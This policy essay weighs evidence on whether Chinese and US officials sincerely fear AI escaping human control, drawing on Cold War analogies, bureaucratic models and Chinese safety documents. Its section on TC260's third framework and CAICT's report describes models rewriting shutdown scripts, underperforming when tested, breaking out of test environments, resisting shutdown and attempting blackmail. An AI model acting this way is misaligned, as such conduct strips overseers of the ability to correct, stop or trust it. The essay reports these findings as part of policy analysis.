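Experts cited by Fortune in 2025 estimated that the United States led China in AI and semiconductors by one to two years at most. While that lead lasts, Beijing has more reasons to exaggerate its concern, and Washington has more to lose by admitting any. An observer might therefore discount Chinese warnings somewhat and treat American silence as weaker evidence of indifference. If China took the lead, much of this would reverse.

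### The Stockholm Appeal

On 19 March 1950, about six months after the Soviet Union became a nuclear power, a peace congress in Stockholm issued an appeal demanding a ban on atomic weapons and "strict international control" to enforce it (Progressive Geographies, *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic Weapons*, 2026). The congress declared that the first government to use such weapons against another country would be guilty of a crime against humanity.

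The Soviet Union sponsored the World Peace Council, which ran the campaign, while continuing to build its own bombs. About 500 million people signed, according to an Encyclopaedia Britannica estimate cited in the Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*. The Chinese signature drive ran from May to November 1950, according to the study *Bellicose peace*, and China entered the Korean War that same year.

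The Appeal suited the Soviet Union because the United States had far more atomic bombs, so condemning first use would have restricted Washington more than Moscow. The campaign also let Moscow pose as a defender of peace in countries it hoped to influence. But Soviet leaders had good reason to fear American bombs, and a frightened Soviet government might have sponsored the same petition. The Appeal therefore shows little about whether they were afraid, and even less about whether they would have given up their own weapons. Letting foreign inspectors into Soviet plants would have been much better evidence that they would.

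Some campaigners may have believed more of it than their sponsors did. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the council's first president, was a committed communist. Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, a sympathetic account, also describes him as acutely aware of the danger from atomic weapons.

### Nuclear winter and the KGB

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the earth, ruining harvests. Sergei Tretyakov, a Soviet and later Russian intelligence officer who defected, claimed that the KGB had made up the story to keep American Pershing missiles out of Western Europe, and that "no one in Moscow ever believed" it. If Tretyakov was right, the Soviet government feigned its concern about nuclear winter.

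The claim comes from *Comrade J*, Pete Earley's 2007 book about Tretyakov. The FBI repeated it in a 2011 paper, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* presents it as fact without citing further evidence. An analyst should treat these three accounts as one defector's story. Even Matt Ridley, a British columnist who favours the story, concedes that Tretyakov's KGB colleagues may have exaggerated their role.

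Legend of Pine Ridge's *Higher Education and National Security* (2011), a pseudonymous blog post, compares the FBI's version with the book. The FBI wrote that the KGB had its report published in a Swedish journal, whereas the book says the KGB spread the findings covertly rather than in a scientific journal. The dates are also a problem. Paul Crutzen and John Birks's paper, which started the scientific debate, appeared in the Swedish journal *Ambio* in 1982. If the Soviet news story Tretyakov remembered was one that appeared in *Moscow News* in April 1984, it came two years too late to influence their paper.

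The science of nuclear winter began in the West. Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter* recounts that *Ambio*'s editors planned a special issue on nuclear war and asked Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. An American group had been studying dust storms on Mars. According to *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a secret CIA assessment from 1984, Soviet research began only in 1983 and came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". Documents collected by Burr (2024) show that an American nuclear weapons laboratory also found in 1983 that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature". According to Semafor's *Russia to target Americans with 'nuclear winter' propaganda, Estonia intelligence says*, later research has suggested milder but possibly still severe effects.

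The KGB probably did not invent the theory of nuclear winter, but Moscow exploited it. The CIA described a large propaganda campaign aimed at foreign scientists, who Moscow hoped would persuade Western governments to cut their arsenals. The agency expected Soviet officials to tell developing countries that smoke from a nuclear war could reach the Southern Hemisphere. It also thought the research helped Soviet scientists keep their access to American computers. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet modeller, had already used a Cray supercomputer in the United States and obtained two versions of an American climate model.

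Soviet scientists also inflated the danger. Their model showed temperatures over the United States falling by about 40°C, while comparable Western studies found drops of around 10°C. *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986), a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, attributes much of the excess to an error that treated dust as smoke, which was equivalent to assuming about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke instead of 225 million. Soviet scientists admitted their errors privately but did not publish a correction until 1985, and later Soviet writing ignored it.

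The Soviet government said much less about nuclear winter at home than abroad. Its news agency covered a May 1984 workshop in Leningrad at length in English, but *Pravda* and *Izvestia* did not mention it. The authorities tried Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who publicised nuclear winter in Moscow, for "aggravated hooliganism", according to Knoblauch's (2014) review of Rubinson's *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014). Goure found that the theory had no visible effect on Soviet civil defence or military strategy. The CIA had suggested watching food stockpiles, because planners who took nuclear winter seriously would have to prepare for about a year of survival instead of 30 days.

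Some Soviet officials seem to have believed in at least a milder version of nuclear winter, even though all of this looks like feigning. The CIA thought Soviet leaders probably expected cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on earth, though it admitted that their private views were "not known". Vitalii Tsygichko, a former member of the General Staff, told the American interviewers that Soviet military analysts had discussed the idea years before American scientists wrote about it. According to the same interviews, Fidel Castro stopped urging Moscow to take a harder line in the early 1980s after Soviet officials explained what nuclear strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. His recollection flatters him, but together with the interviews it makes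 Tretyakov's "no one" hard to accept.

The lack of change in Soviet strategy is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. The CIA expected Soviet officials to demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof" because nuclear winter conflicted with their war plans. Knoblauch cites the historian Lawrence Badash's argument that the Reagan administration used nuclear winter to promote its existing policies, including deterrence and even its missile defence programme. Soviet publications used nuclear winter to attack the same programme.

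### Why a motive to feign doesn't prove feigning

A sincere government can have the same motives as an insincere one. A lagging government that really fears runaway AI has an especially good reason to want the leader to slow down, because the leader will probably build the dangerous system first. It may also want more chips for its hospitals and factories, and praise at the United Nations.

Suppose 90 per cent of sincere governments would warn about AI, and 20 per cent of insincere ones would do so even with nothing to gain. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so a warning raises the probability of sincerity from 40 per cent to 75 per cent. If the prospect of getting chips would lead 80 per cent of insincere governments to give the warning, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the probability rises only to 43 per cent. The warning is then almost useless as evidence of sincerity, but it would be evidence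 of insincerity only if insincere governments were more likely than sincere ones to give it.

Analysts can learn more by watching what a government does once expressing concern can no longer get it what they suspect it wants. Suppose they suspect Verania of feigning concern to get chips from a rival. If Verania refuses to adopt safety rules unless it gets the chips, it may be insincere, or it may be sincere and bargaining for both. If it adopts expensive rules after the rival has firmly ruled out selling the chips, its desire for them no longer explains its behavior well.

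## Whose beliefs count inside a government

One office of a government may exaggerate its fear of AI while another is really afraid and a third has never thought about it. "China believes" and "Washington believes" are shorthand for a mixture of such views. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected American and Chinese officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Donald Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since governments can exchange test methods without creating a global rule. But an observer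 who had heard only Bessent would think Washington was more worried about AI than an observer who had heard only Trump would.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely regarding AI as powerful but governable. That description could be true of nearly all of them but wrong about the few who would decide whether to stop a dangerous project.

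### Allison's models and a test

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American political scientist Graham Allison offered two alternatives to the usual explanation of a state's actions as the choices of a single rational actor. In the organisational model, a state's actions are the output of large organisations following their routines. Moscow wanted secrecy, for example, but Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites as they did at home and at first left them uncamouflaged, which helped American analysts identify them. In the bureaucratic model, a state's actions result from bargaining among officials whose posts give them different interests, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

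Either process can mislead a foreign observer of AI policy. If a government told its censors to guard against runaway AI, they would probably extend the chatbot tests they already run, and outsiders might conclude that the government cared only about censorship. A weak rule might be a compromise between a ministry that fears runaway AI and one that does not.

An analyst can first name a decision, then weight each actor's beliefs by how much influence that actor has over it. A general's opinion of AI matters a great deal if the decision is whether to deploy an autonomous weapon, but very little if it is whether a private company should pause a training run.

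Averaging the weighted opinions won't always work, because some actors can block a decision alone. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, Verania, the science ministry has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a pause, the economics ministry 60 per cent and the army 30 per cent. The average is 60 per cent. But if a pause needs all three to agree, and they decide independently, the chance of a pause is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16 per cent. If Verania's president can overrule all three, their beliefs matter only to the extent that they change the president's.

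### The Chinese actors

China is closest to the last case, since Xi Jinping could probably settle any of these decisions personally. But the information that reaches him depends on a crowded system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 analysis of the planned US-China talks on AI safety, calls that system "fragmented by design". Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders.

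Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang sit with Xi on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo. Cai, Xi's chief of staff, belongs to the party commissions on national security and cyberspace. The cyberspace commission supervises the CAC, the internet regulator, and Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top quickly by this route. Ding oversees economic planning and the national science programme, so what reaches Xi through him is more likely to concern growth and technology. He Lifeng, a vice premier, handles trade talks with Washington, and Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, handles the industrial base.

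Each body below them has its own form of control over AI. The last column of the table is an inference from what each body does, not a report of what its officials think.

| Body | Hold over AI | Danger its work makes most visible |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers generative AI services before release | Forbidden content and data leaks |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | Unreliable products and dependence on foreign suppliers |
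| Economic planner (NDRC) | Steers investment and computing infrastructure | Falling behind, or wasting money |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs intelligence and counter-intelligence | Espionage and sabotage |
| Armed forces (PLA) | Adopt AI for their own use | An enemy's advantage, or a weapon that fails |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in talks | Exclusion from international rule-making |

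China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The minister has far more power than a professor who says the same thing. But an intelligence chief who talks about AI risk is at least as likely to mean foreign spies as AI escaping human control.

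The CAC's rules on generative AI are an example of bargaining inside the government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, says that the regulator greatly softened its 2023 rules between the draft and the final text because other parts of the bureaucracy objected. These officials worried about the economy and competition with the United States, and did not want censorship to hold back the AI industry. The final text therefore reflects a compromise rather than the considered belief of "China". Sheehan adds that the party's leaders then took a more direct interest in AI, which they had previously left to the CAC as a matter of managing public opinion.

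Foreigners mostly meet diplomats, who have the least power. Asia Society judges that China's foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the planners, regulators or armed forces. A Chinese diplomat could sincerely believe that AI might escape human control and still be unable to stop an experiment. Since 2018 the military's science and technology commission has run local groups that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users, so the PLA can send the leadership its own assessment of frontier AI without consulting the civilian regulators.

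### How an idea climbs

Scientists have little formal power in Beijing, so their warnings matter if they persuade someone who has more. Academics are among the main sources of policy ideas for the party leadership, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which traces concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. By 2021 the science ministry had published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. In 2023 prominent scientists began signing international statements about extinction, and in July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant.

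The last step was most visible in April 2025, when the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert briefs the country's top officials. The April session was only the second on AI, after one in 2018 where the computer scientist Gao Wen spoke. The official readout mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

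The expert in April was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Three months later he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety group, he said that AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it was in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each improved system helps build the next.

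The Politburo may have heard this warning in April, but nobody outside the room knows what Zheng said in the briefing, and safety took up one slide of the Shanghai speech. Concordia AI also notes that Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI, so the choice of Zheng as speaker is little evidence that the leaders wanted to hear about it. The speech does show that someone with recent access to all 24 members of the Politburo took loss of control seriously.

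Andrew Yao's case is almost the reverse, because he has warned the public a great deal but his access to leaders is less certain. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and taught many of the country's leading AI scientists and entrepreneurs. In 2024 he told a Shanghai audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. That year Xi sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work, but the letter does not show that Xi shared his fear. In July 2025 Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who also warns about loss of control, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official account does not specify which risks they discussed.

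Sheehan says the evidence that Yao's message has reached China's top leaders is circumstantial. When asked what those leaders understand about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know".

The scientists' own sincerity is much easier to establish. Yao has made the same argument to Chinese and foreign audiences, and already had as much prestige as a Chinese scientist could want. But only a few people make this case prominently, and they do so through many statements and organisations. Between them, Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the brain-inspired AI researcher Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying have joined Western scientists in public statements, served on United Nations and government advisory bodies, and backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. An analyst who treated each statement or organisation as a separate sign of Chinese concern would be counting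 the same people several times.

### CnAISDA

Foreign officials who want to discuss runaway AI with China are likely to meet CnAISDA first. It grew out of rivalry between Chinese institutions as well as concern about AI. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that seemed to be competing to become the Chinese counterpart, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe CnAISDA as a coalition that let the government avoid choosing one of the competitors.

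CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced it publicly. It is centred on Tsinghua University and uses the university's address and telephone number. Its other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry, including CAICT. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures.

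CnAISDA has no power to regulate anyone and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The same three writers reported no change after that summer's World AI Conference in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In 2026 Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that does no testing.

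The organization seems aimed at a foreign audience. Its website was only in English, and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and that the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in them.

It is less clear whether the group speaks for the state. Fu wrote that the founders had government support, and in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the economic planner, became the first official to confirm this publicly. That support gives the group permission to operate, but not a mandate to speak for the government. Beijing can commit itself plainly when it wants to. In July 2026, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement of a new World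 AI Cooperation Organization on behalf of the Chinese government.

A government that feared runaway AI might well have approved CnAISDA, but so might one that only wanted a seat at foreign meetings, because CnAISDA needed few resources and bound nobody. Its existence is therefore weak evidence of what the leadership believes. Its network structure isn't a sign of bad faith either, since Canada, France and India chose something similar. CnAISDA's launch document mentions AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans", while France and India did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their own institutes. This is good evidence of what CnAISDA's founders believe, but evidence about the state would come from Beijing giving CnAISDA money, staff and the right to examine Chinese models before release. AI Frontiers also says these steps would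 be a stronger sign of concern at the top.

### The American actors

The disagreements are easier to see in Washington. Trump has the most say over any agreement with China. In October 2026 he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton rejected calls to pause AI development, saying no American should think it "a good strategy", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). David Sacks, the previous AI czar, has supported the idea of a slowdown and still advises the president.

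Treasury leads the AI talks with China, mainly because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had entrusted to Bessent. Asia Society points out that Treasury has little history in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. Trump did not name Treasury or Commerce among the leaders of his new AI body, according to the announcement reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the body has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. So Bessent discusses AI risk with Beijing but is not among those leading the president's assessment of it.

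CAISI, part of Commerce, has the government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models, but it can't block a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Commerce also controls chip exports. In November Bessent complained that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, but that Commerce "has the pen". Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, reported that Commerce did not immediately respond. That dispute was about chips, but a measure to prevent loss of control could also stall if the department with authority over it didn't act, even with four others in favour.

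The Pentagon decides much about how the armed forces use AI, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, helps lead the new force. Congress has passed no broad AI law, but it funds those programmes, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty. Congress can also make officials explain themselves. After the Megaspeed dispute, members of both parties demanded records or testimony, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick over Nvidia chip exports?*. China has no equivalent, so its government probably looks more united from abroad than it is.

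The American laboratories are the easiest actors to misclassify. Their leaders have warned loudly that AI could go rogue, but Trump has largely dismissed the warnings, so a Chinese analyst would be wrong to quote those executives as proof of what the US government believes. The quotations would still help predict a pause, because no federal agency clearly has the power to order one and the companies can stop their own training runs. Sacks told them as much when he said to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

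| Decision | Most say in China | Most say in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a company's training run | Xi, if he intervenes; otherwise the company, under pressure from regulators and planners | The company |
| Sign an agreement with the rival | Xi | The president, and the Senate for a treaty |
| Deploy a military AI system | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | The president and the Pentagon, within budgets set by Congress |

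Chinese officials already seem to make this kind of calculation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they blame the latest chip restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration, and therefore see reason to protect Xi's relationship with the president. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised them to negotiate with the "friendly pockets" of Trump's team.

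### Turnover and bureaucratic capacity

Trump has about two years left in office, so a Chinese observer also has to guess what the next president will believe. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. Eight months later, Trump took office and within hours cancelled Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, and the Geneva channel lapsed. Xi faces no such deadline, so an observer can expect his beliefs to shape Chinese policy for longer. But the policy also depends heavily on him, and his private views are hard to learn.

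Asia Society blames the failure of the Geneva channel mainly on its staffing. Diplomats and White House generalists ran it without involving institutions that had both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. The change of president seems at least as good an explanation, since a new administration that wanted the talks could have sent better-qualified people.

The broader argument is more persuasive. Talks that lead to action require technical evaluation, national-security authority, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to the top leaders, and neither government has an institution that combines them. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the models are not the people who can give orders. The problem arises even with the planned US-China hotline for AI incidents. One investor quoted in The Straits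 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would sit at each end.

If this is right, broken promises are weaker evidence of insincerity than they look. Suppose a government with one competent AI agency would keep a summit promise 80 per cent of the time if sincere and 20 per cent if not. A broken promise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and lowers a 40 per cent probability of sincerity to about 14 per cent. A government whose agencies obstruct one another might keep the promise 30 per cent of the time if sincere and 10 per cent if not. The ratio is then 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, and the probability falls only to about 34 per cent.

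A government can't blame a lack of capacity forever, because it chooses how much to build. Britain had a working institute soon after deciding it wanted one. If Beijing or Washington still has nobody in charge of frontier AI several years after its leaders first called the danger serious, that absence is evidence about what the leaders believe.

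## Official documents and leaders' speeches

Most evidence about what either government thinks of runaway AI consists of published texts, and most of those are weak evidence because a government loses very little by publishing a warning. Analysts rank the texts as evidence by who issued them, whether they are binding, and whom they were written for. They also check whether the Chinese and English versions match.

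### How analysts rank a text

In China, a decision of the party's Central Committee outranks a regulator's guidelines, which outrank a technical committee's framework or a think tank's report. Alarming language often appears in lower-ranking documents, which are not binding. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, wrote of risks to "even human survival" and described ways people might lose control of AI. But the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Treating the committee's report as the leadership's view would therefore have overstated official support for its warning.

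Whether a document is binding matters because officials and companies must act on a binding text, so a false warning in it wastes their effort. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in three annual versions, is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to an American standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after publishing the first version, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after publishing the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A government that didn't believe its warning would have some reason to leave it out of a text that its regulators were going to use.

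The intended audience is harder to establish. TC260 wrote the first version partly for foreigners. The stated aim in its official English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), is to promote "consensus and coordinated efforts" among governments, companies and others. But Sheehan and Singer judge that the second version was mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative.

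TC260 launched the third version at the same domestic event on 14 September 2026, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). By the next day, a foreign ministry spokesman was citing it in reply to journalists' questions about American warnings, so it was soon being used for both domestic and foreign audiences.

Analysts who can read Chinese should rely on the Chinese text. The English contents page of TC260's bilingual *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) misspells "management" and translates the same Chinese word, *yansheng*, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. An English reader might think these were two categories of risk. The English wording of the second version is more misleading, because it uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists, which is misuse.

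### Three versions of one warning

In the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, TC260 treated loss of control as a remote possibility. It could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so end up "competing with humans for control", as a Reuters report in The Straits Times paraphrased it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a declaration of principles and the second to an instruction manual.

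In the September 2025 version of its framework, TC260 kept the same sequence of events but added a trigger, "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", as translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). It also added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix in which it first asks for human control at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, it proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that this version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

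TC260 switched to the present tense in the third version, whose preface states that AI has "already shown" a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The preface calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human anticipation and control. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, used very similar words in Shanghai that July. The resemblance suggests that his concern was no longer confined to scientists' speeches, though it doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from him.

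The third version also describes behaviour that researchers have reported in existing models. TC260 lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions among the inherent risks of AI models, next to hallucination. A box gives three examples:

- Some models disabled or rewrote the scripts that were supposed to shut them down.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done.
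- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, although the box names no company. TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety tests.

*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes the precautions in an appendix on AI agents. The appendix says each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk operations, and operators should withdraw a retired agent's credentials and shut down any processes it leaves running. These precautions would do little for censorship but would help contain a runaway agent. They would also help against hackers, so they fit a fear of misuse as well.

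Counting how often *shikong* appears would exaggerate the change. TC260 calls agents whose behaviour is *shikong* a "prominent" risk in a principle on keeping AI under human control, but it also uses the word in a passage on warehouses and production lines to describe a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts the others.

### Innovation as the first priority

One page after the preface's warning, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*). In the same sentence, it makes preventing AI risks the framework's starting point and goal, and asks for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. A sceptic who quoted only the "first priority" phrase as proof that the warning is for show would leave this out. In the principles that follow, TC260 tells officials to tolerate errors in new applications through supervised trials, and to act promptly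 against dangers to human survival. These passages don't establish what would happen if a profitable model looked dangerous.

Officials who thought runaway AI possible but unlikely would probably have written both passages, and so would officials who took no interest in the danger but wanted the framework to look complete. The "first priority" phrase is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing thinks AI could escape. It is somewhat better evidence of how much growth Beijing would give up to prevent an escape, because it agrees with a saying that Chinese policy advisers often repeat, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan (2024) cites the saying in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* as a sign of how much the leadership still worries about falling behind the United States.

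At least one passage looks like diplomacy. TC260 lists interruptions to chip and software supplies, caused by "certain countries" using export controls, among the inherent safety risks of AI. An embargo isn't a flaw in an AI model, and including it fits the suspicion that Beijing talks about safety partly to get chips. That is a reason to discount this passage, but it doesn't show that TC260 invented the passages about models resisting shutdown.

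The publicity inside China was calmer than the text. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster CNR, covered grading risks, testing products and leaving room for innovation. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, drew attention to contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the testing of safeguards. Neither this article nor Xinhua's short notice contains the word *shikong*. This counts against the idea that Beijing is using fear of runaway AI to make the public accept more control, since the publicity was an easy opportunity to do so. It does less to rule out the possibility that the warnings are meant for foreigners.

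### CAICT's lower ranking

The most direct evidence against urgent concern comes from CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. In a report of 24 November 2025, CAICT accepted that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) might become self-aware and escape control, but gave the risk "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it rated medium. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that loss of control scored very high for severity but low for near-term likelihood and maturity. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

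CAICT therefore accepts that loss of control could happen but doubts that it will happen soon. That is an ordinary scientific position with no obvious propaganda value, so the ranking is evidence that at least one influential Chinese institution believes what it publishes. But its position is discouraging for a rival that hopes for an agreement to stop building dangerous systems.

CAICT's next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), came out two months later and showed more concern about current models. It describes one experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in up to 84 per cent of trials to avoid being shut down. It lists "technical loss of control" among systemic problems that older security methods can't handle. But it also notes, apparently with approval, that governments have shifted their focus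 from broad risks to those that hold back industry.

CAICT's own testing seems to have moved the same way. The first version of its safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". The May 2025 update covered only hallucination, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

CAICT's ranking and TC260's third framework don't strictly contradict each other. Ten months separate them, and in that time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two bodies also answer to different agencies. CAICT works for the ministry that promotes industry, while TC260 drafted its framework under the CAC's guidance. An analyst can't tell from these texts how much of the difference comes from new evidence and how much from the institutions.

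### The party and its leaders

The most authoritative Chinese text on the subject came from the July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee held about once every five years to set economic and social policy. The official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the line more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for new rules.

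The clause doesn't name a danger, so Sheehan looked at the text around it. The clause appears in a part of the document about public security, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, while a separate section deals with online content. He concludes that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind rather than censorship. That seems right, but the clause directly follows one on cybersecurity, so hackers remain as plausible a worry as runaway AI. The official commentaries didn't resolve this. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, called for research into the safety of large general-purpose models.

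Xi Jinping came closer to naming loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he said that AI should "always remain under human control". Xi's rank makes the statement important, but it wasn't new. His Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in October 2023, as had expert advisers to the science ministry in 2021. Xi also asked the authorities to watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, which are two of the categories in TC260's framework. The framework lists AI slipping out of human control as a derivative risk, along with damage to the environment, culture and social structure, so a listener who knew it could take Xi to mean any of these.

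The table compares what other officials said about AI in September 2026 with Xi's remarks, as The Straits Times and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reported them.

| Speaker | Occasion | On human control | On American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Shanghai conference, July | AI should "always remain under human control" | None reported |
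| Chen Yixin, state security minister | Article in a government outlet, 13 September | None reported | Names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | Reply to journalists, 15 September | Safeguards should stop AI "getting out of control" | Refers to warnings from "some in the US AI industry" but names no model |
| Sun Lei, diplomat at the UN | Remarks on military AI, September | Urges caution, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race | None reported |

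Chen's article is good evidence that China's security service fears American AI, but much weaker evidence that it fears runaway AI, because a hostile state could use either model to attack Chinese infrastructure. Chen may also have been thinking of agents that attack on their own, as OpenAI's had done two months earlier, in which case a single sentence would express both fears.

Guo named the danger, but he was repeating Xi. He spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", the same two categories Xi had used in July, and of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan points out that senior party figures used that last phrase for years when they seemed to mean national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. Guo then argued that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should lead, which is Beijing's usual position on AI governance.

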